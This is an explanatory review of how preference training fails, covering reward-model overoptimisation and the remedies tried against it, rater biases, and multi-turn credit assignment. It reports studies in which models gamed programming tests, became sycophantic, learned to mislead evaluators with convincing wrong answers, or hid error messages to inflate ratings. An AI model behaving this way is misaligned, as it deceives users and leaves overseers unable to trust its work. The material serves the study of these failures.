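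These results are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. It used no human labels and included no reinforcement learning runs.

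The theory also assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise to replies that nobody has compared, so the formula is not a strict upper limit for them.

### Methods without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the gap between the two replies is large enough. They tried seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human ones.

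Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. When the constraint was loose, the policies did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

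Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to replies missing from the dataset, because the loss does not determine their probabilities. In a small artificial task with one labelled pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The usual training statistics were of little use for detecting the problem. For a given model size, the win rate had no clear relationship with how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred reply.

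### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and distrust scores that differ between them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four reward models give reply A a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give reply B a score of 1.5. Reply A has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but reply B ranks higher when the lowest score is used.

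| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0 | 1.5 |

The mean favours A because of one outlier, and the two cautious rules favour B.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was about 75%. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance.

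Results with human preference data were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models with different random seeds and trained several reward models from each. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. Before combining scores with rules such as taking the lowest, the researchers had to align the reward models' arbitrary zero points.

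An ensemble of reward models can't correct errors that all its members share. In training for helpfulness, the share of replies formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, even with the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all make the same errors far from their training data, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

When used as a judge, a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies detected less overoptimisation than PaLM 2, which had not seen that data. Experiments may therefore overstate how well remedies work when their gold model resembles the proxies.

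*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies on larger models. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means exploiting the tests in a programming task instead of solving it.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Gaming | Programs correct |
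|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with averaged ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| PPO with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The KL penalty and the ensemble each removed less than half of the gaming and lost much of the gain in helpfulness. The auditor, the paper's method, is a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity to detect suspicious replies and lowers their reward. Among the policies trained with PPO, the one trained with the auditor did best on every measure except helpfulness, where plain PPO scored slightly higher. Even with the auditor, gaming was almost five times as common as before PPO.

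### Pessimism about unfamiliar replies

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble is a form of pessimism, which means treating uncertain rewards as if they were low. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) examine how much pessimism is needed when rare replies are the most likely to have wrong scores.

Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent reply only 1% of the time, and the reward model is off by 1 on that reply and correct on all others. Its mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is then only 0.01, although it is wrong exactly where it matters most. Huang and colleagues measure how far a target policy $\pi^*$ relies on rare replies by its coverage:

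$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A policy that always gives the excellent reply has $C = 100$. For any selection method, however many replies it samples, there are provably cases in which it falls short of the target policy by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.25 here.

They also prove that best-of-n gets worse once $n$ passes a threshold. Their pessimistic alternative penalises the probability ratio itself, whereas KL divergence uses its logarithm. Raising the probability of the excellent reply from 1% to 100% gives a KL divergence of only 4.6 but an average ratio of 100, so the new penalty discourages heavy reliance on rare replies much more strongly. The method applies this penalty by accepting some samples and rejecting others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose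 and then fell as $n$ increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall. Developers still have to choose the strength of the penalty.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, which adjusts how strongly to select for the proxy reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that guarding against low absolute reward is not enough, so it considers regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

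### Collecting new labels

Developers can also stop periodically, collect preferences on the current policy's replies and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each round adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

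Four rounds would therefore add about $1.39\beta d$ to the gold reward of a single round. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a simulated gold reward, collecting labels on 1,000 instructions each round. After one round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best. Using only the latest labels also prevented the collapse, so the benefit came partly from labelling new replies, not just from having more data.

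Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated retraining can also give the policy and its evaluator the same blind spots.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they started each round from the original policy and trained it against the new reward model. When they continued from the latest policy, it did not recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

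## What do human raters reward by mistake?

Human raters sometimes prefer a wrong reply because it agrees with the user, looks thorough or is persuasive. A reward model learns these preferences along with the sensible ones. More labels from the same raters can help it predict their judgements but can't correct the mistakes in them, because even a model that predicted every choice perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. Such mistakes differ from ordinary disagreement, where raters want different things and none of them has to be wrong.

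### How a small tilt grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives that reply a reward about 0.20 higher than the correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.20/\beta}$, according to the formula for the best policy. If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 65% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, and more than 99.9% of the time at InstructGPT's setting of 0.02.

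Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule. Let $g$ be 1 for replies that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest. Training changes how often the behaviour occurs by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's replies. When $\beta$ is small, this correlation depends mostly on the highest-scoring replies, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average. The final rate also depends on the starting rate. If the reference policy in the example agreed 0.1% of the time, training at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise this to only 0.7%.

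Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a tilt, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions as $n$ grew, and less so on the others.

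### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often backed down even when they had been right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

The researchers then looked for a cause in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the replies in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six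 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

In a further test, crowdworkers without internet access read 266 misconceptions and, for each, chose between a persuasive reply that endorsed it and a reply that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsement higher than the explanation in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the endorsement higher in 95% of all cases. The test was severe because the researchers had selected each endorsement from 4,096 samples for its high reward.

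Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so that stage can't be the only cause.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The gap below is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

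| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both replies agreed equally. Much of the preference for agreement involved valid claims, which is evidence against the simple explanation that raters like flattery. The figures also suggest that the way developers collect choices matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts produce more sycophantic rewards, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

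Some sycophancy arises after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

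According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the user ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

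OpenAI's tests before release partly relied on the same kind of judgement. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It released the model because the trial users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since said it will hold back releases over behavioural problems even when trial results are good.

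OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of one reply records how the user felt when they read it, before any impulsive decision has had consequences.

### Length and formatting

Longer replies often contain more information, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement in reward came from length alone. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, training increased the average reply from 100 to 230 tokens, but the reward barely rose among replies of similar length. Only 2% of the gain came from anything other than length, compared with 27% and 53% on two datasets whose labels did not come from hired raters.

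The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length $L$, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The resulting policy beat the starting model 56% of the time, nearly matching the 58% that PPO achieved with the learned reward. AI judges made these comparisons and may themselves favour long replies. But length can't explain the whole result, because the longest of eight replies from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those replies were longer than the trained policy's.

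Length bias comes partly from raters' preference for longer replies and partly from a fitting error that magnifies it. The labels favoured longer replies only slightly, but the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

Formatting also influences raters. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that human voters in Chatbot Arena favoured longer replies with more bold text and lists. GPT-4 generally favoured these features more strongly, and also favoured emojis and links, which people did not. Given pairs of replies that were identical except for bold text, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time.

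Very little biased data is enough to pass a bias toward formatting on to a reward model. The researchers trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs from which they had removed formatting, and it chose a list over the same text without one 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs in which the list always won raised this to 77.5%. DPO training on labels from these reward models made the policy use more bold text and lists.

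### Persuasive but wrong

A convincing wrong answer is harder for a reader to catch than padding or flattery. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training makes people worse at judging a model's answers. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, while computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

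For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy on a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward model based on careful human judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program.

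| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. The students put in no less effort and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

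When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The programming result is weaker evidence about preference learning than the reading results, because its reward was a stand-in and theirs were learned from people. All the policies had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time limits, as many paid raters do.

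### When raters see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater can only judge what is visible. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer usually hasn't seen the web pages the model read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training learns in such cases. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $o(s)$ the part the rater sees, and $G(s)$ the true value of the outcome. The rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened and judges by the average value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted reward is, up to a constant,

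$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program, and the rater sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −5. The assistant can switch off error messages, which makes a failure harder to fix and lowers its value to −6. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages are on.

Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and fails. If it leaves error messages on, the rater sees the failure and values it at −5. If it switches them off, the log contains nothing about the program. The rater then thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, worth −6, and a 70% chance that the assistant never tried, worth 0, so the expected value is $0.3 \times (-6) = -1.8$. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model therefore chooses the log that hides the failure 96% of the time. If half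 of all installations fail, hiding errors raises the average fitted reward by 1.6 and lowers the average true value by 0.5.

In general, let $q$ be the rater's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, and $c$ the extra cost of hiding one. Training favours hiding when

$$q\,(5 + c) < 5$$

With $c = 1$, the rater has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before honest logging wins.

But too much suspicion also causes harm. Suppose the installation is so likely to fail that the assistant should not try. If it doesn't try, the log is silent, and a rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values that log at −5.4. Training then favours a pointless attempt with full logging, because even a visible failure scores −5.

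Lang and colleagues name two problems. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better because the rater overestimates it more. In overjustification, the policy gives up true value to avoid being underestimated. They proved that at least one of these problems must occur when what happened fully determines what the rater sees and the best policies under the fitted reward differ from the truly best ones. The result also applies to DPO.

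A learning algorithm that is given the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for them. In four small simulated cases, this produced the best policy three times, once by luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A success with error messages switched off looked identical to an ordinary one, so the rater's choices could not show whether the two were worth the same. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each rater believes.

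### Do corrections work?

The simplest correction is to penalise the unwanted feature. In the earlier example, where agreeing with a false belief earned 0.20 too much reward, subtracting 0.20 would stop training from increasing agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty would require a reliable way to detect that the user is wrong and that the reply agrees.

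Penalties can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B using GRPO with a length penalty of up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
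| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty made the replies shorter, as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score confident replies higher. They call this shift from one bias to another *bias substitution*. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the loss of accuracy, so something besides confidence may have changed.

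They also prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the test includes the true rewards, because the outcome also depends on which replies the policy writes after training. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

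Better instructions for raters could address the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format bias in a dataset whose labels came from separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. But GPT-4 produced those labels, so this is only indirect evidence about people. Criteria can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values they considered likely to encourage sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with AI judges whose criteria emphasised them. Inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher than with criteria that played those values down.

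The evidence for using expert raters is mixed. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in its users' ratings, but the experienced evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. Sharma and colleagues suggest giving raters help, such as AI systems that criticise a reply or argue against it. According to Wen and colleagues, most studies of such help had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors.

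## What is lost when one reply is treated as the whole task?

Single-turn training scores each reply as if the task ended there. A summary task does end there, but in a conversation or a task that needs tools, a reply also affects what the user or tool does next, and single-turn training doesn't score that effect. A useful question can therefore score lower than a confident guess. The problem would largely disappear if raters judged every reply by where it was likely to lead. Some evidence suggests that people judge this way when they can foresee what comes next, but a rater looking at half a conversation often can't.

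### Bandits and decision processes

Ouyang and colleagues describe training InstructGPT in "a bandit environment which presents a random customer prompt and expects a response". The environment then gives a reward based on the reward model and "ends the episode", so the policy makes only one choice per episode.

In a Markov decision process, an action also affects the situation the policy faces next. The policy is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment draws the next state $s'$ from the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. In a conversation, the state is everything said so far, the action is the model's reply, and the user's response completes the next state. The policy tries to maximise its total reward over $T$ turns:

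$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards. A bandit is the special case where $T = 1$. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework to contrast preference training with agent training.

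| | Preference training | Training an agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | One fixed prompt | Changes after every action |
| What the model sees | The whole state | Part of the state |
| Actions | Text | Text and tool calls |
| After an action | The episode ends | A new state, partly due to chance |
| Reward | One score for the reply | A reward for finishing, sometimes also for progress |

A model that books restaurants, for example, can't see which tables are free until it queries the booking service.

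The total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. Single-turn training drops the second term. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0, which they call "an unexplained decision" for chat systems such as ChatGPT.

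### Long prompts don't solve the problem

In "single-turn" training, each reply is scored on its own, though the prompt can contain a long conversation. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) describes a common way of preparing conversation data that trains the model only on the final reply. In a five-turn conversation, the first four replies then serve only as context. Training on all five replies still doesn't credit any of them for what happens later in the conversation.

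In the restaurant example, the user's answer "near the station" helps the model propose a suitable place. The proposal receives a high score, but the question that prompted the user's answer gets no credit for it.

### A question against a guess

Suppose a user asks for a table at Luigi's, which has two branches, and is equally likely to mean either. If the assistant books one immediately, it is right half the time. If it first asks which branch the user means, it makes the right booking 90% of the time and fails only when the user never answers. A rater who sees only the two replies picks the immediate booking 70% of the time, because the task looks finished.

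The Bradley–Terry model then gives the booking a reward 0.85 higher than the question. If the reference policy asks half the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.1$ asks only about 0.02% of the time. The average reward rises, but the share of correct bookings falls from 70% to 50%. The reward model fits the labels perfectly, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

Now suppose the rater sees how both conversations end, picks the one with the correct booking, and flips a coin if both or neither succeeded. Only the conversation with the question succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.5 = 45\%$ of cases, only the one with the immediate booking succeeds in $0.1 \times 0.5 = 5\%$, and the remaining 50% are coin flips. The rater therefore picks the question 70% of the time. With these labels, the same training produces a policy that almost always asks and gets about 90% of bookings right.

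Asking takes up the user's time, so it isn't always better than guessing. If we subtract 0.1 for the extra exchange, asking is worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the assistant should guess whenever it is more than 80% sure of the branch.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, make the same argument about raters. To compare a clarifying question with a direct answer, a rater would have to know how the user will respond and how the model will use that response. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's labellers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the labellers had little chance to reward clarifying questions when such questions matter most.

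Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, tested labels that take the next exchange into account. They used real search queries, many with several possible meanings, and had a model write six clarifying questions for each. They ranked these questions in two ways. The first used Starling, a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The second used simulated users, each of whom wanted a particular answer. These users responded to the clarifying question, and the researchers counted how often the model's final answer was the one the user wanted. They then trained models on each ranking with DPO. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of expected answers a model gave with the share of its answers that were correct.

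| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, then DPO on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, then DPO on later outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on later outcomes beat the single-turn reward model by 4 to 6 points. Some of this gain may not come from looking ahead, because these labels also used the correct answers, which Starling did not have. The models in the last three rows always ask a question, so the comparison is about which question to ask.

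A Llama 2 model that could choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, well below the 32.8 of the model that always asked. Its choices matched human judgements of which queries were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was better at recognising when it could safely answer without asking (61.9% against 55.4%). The paper conjectures that ordinary assistants rarely ask because raters favour complete but presumptuous answers, but the experiment did not test this on human raters.

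### Histories the model didn't write

The conversations in a preference dataset usually contain replies from an earlier or different model. When users talk to the trained model, the conversation history instead contains that model's replies and the users' reactions to them. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch *covariate shift*.

Suppose a new model handles 95% of conversations well when the user has already given all the details, and 60% when some are missing. In the dataset, 90% of conversation histories are complete because the earlier model asked good questions, so the new model does well on $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$ of the dataset. If the new model asks fewer questions and only half of its own histories are complete, it does well on 77.5% of real conversations, a drop that no test on the dataset would reveal.

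Online training, in which the policy writes fresh replies, doesn't fix this if the histories still come from the dataset. Gao and colleagues isolated the effect by training only the last reply and varying the source of the earlier turns. When the current policy produced those turns in conversation with a simulated user, the average win rate rose by 2 to 4 percentage points with each of three algorithms.

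### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$, but a rater who checks single steps would see a model that is nearly always right. Improving single steps still helps, since at 99% per step the chance of completing the task rises to 82%.

In reality, steps are rarely independent. A wrong assumption early on can spoil everything that follows, but a model may also correct its mistakes. If the model in the example corrected four out of every five errors, only 1% of its steps would leave an error uncorrected, and it too would complete 82% of tasks.

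Research on imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert, explains how errors can lead to more errors. Suppose the policy has a probability $\varepsilon$ of departing from the expert's choice at each of $H$ steps, and each step is worth at most 1 point. After a mistake at step $t$, the policy may find itself in situations the expert never faced, with no examples to follow, and lose every remaining point. The expected loss is then up to about

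$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, this loss is 0.5 of 10 points on a 10-step task but 8 of 40 points on a 40-step task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell with the result that losses can grow with $H^2$.

In a method called DAgger, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the policy acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains again with these examples included. This helps if mistakes can be undone. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), if one mistake loses at most $\mu$ points, the total loss over $H$ steps grows with $\mu H$ instead of $H^2$. Without such an assumption, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the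 $H^2$ growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert as it goes. Most mistakes in a chat can be undone because the user can object, but an agent that deletes a file or sends a payment may be unable to undo it.

These theorems concern imitation, so they apply most directly when a model learns from demonstrations. Errors also compound for models trained over many turns. Single-turn training makes this worse because the model gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and because a reply that prevents later errors, such as checking a date before booking, earns no extra reward for doing so.

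### Which reply deserves the credit?

Developers who reward replies for what happens later have to work out which replies made the difference. The agent tasks in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), which include coding and calling tools, give one reward at the end for success. If an agent fails after 20 replies because of a wrong assumption in the third, this reward alone doesn't show which reply was at fault.

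Repeated attempts eventually show which replies matter, but slowly. If a better third reply raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, an agent needs roughly 200 complete attempts with each version of that reply before the difference can be clearly distinguished from chance, whereas a rater can compare the two versions in a minute.

Single-turn training leaves credit assignment to the rater, who has to guess how much each reply will matter. Sometimes a reply's merit becomes clear only later. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller whose opening price seems far too high but is part of a strategy that leads to a better sale.

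### Treating each token as an action

PPO treats each token as an action, but its value network predicts reward only up to the end of the reply. Knox and colleagues call this treatment of tokens a common source of confusion, because it can make PPO seem to solve a problem with many steps. Writing a reply token by token is a way of choosing one large action, and the human takes no part in it.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO also has a token-level interpretation. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and the next state is simply the text with that token added. Let $V^*$ be the value under the best policy, with the KL penalty included. For that policy,

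$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

When we add this up over a whole reply, all the values in the middle cancel and the value at the end is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$V^*(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt, just as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did in the original derivation. DPO can therefore turn a judgement of a whole reply into a score for each token. In one example, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted the wrong salary and job level. The trained model's token scores identified both errors.

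This derivation requires the next state to be certain once the model has chosen a token. That is true within a reply, but not after it, when a user or tool responds. If we repeat the calculation for a conversation, with a whole reply $y_h$ as the action at turn $h$, an extra term appears:

$$\sum_h r(s_h, y_h) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_h \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + \sum_h \Big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1})\big]\Big)$$

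The last sum is luck, meaning how much better or worse the responses to the assistant were than expected. It doesn't cancel when two conversations are compared, because even conversations that start with the same request usually get different responses. Suppose the assistant asks two users which branch of Luigi's they mean, and one answers while the other leaves. The first conversation is now worth about 1 and the second 0, although both were worth 0.9 when the assistant asked. A loss without the luck term attributes the whole difference to the assistant's replies.

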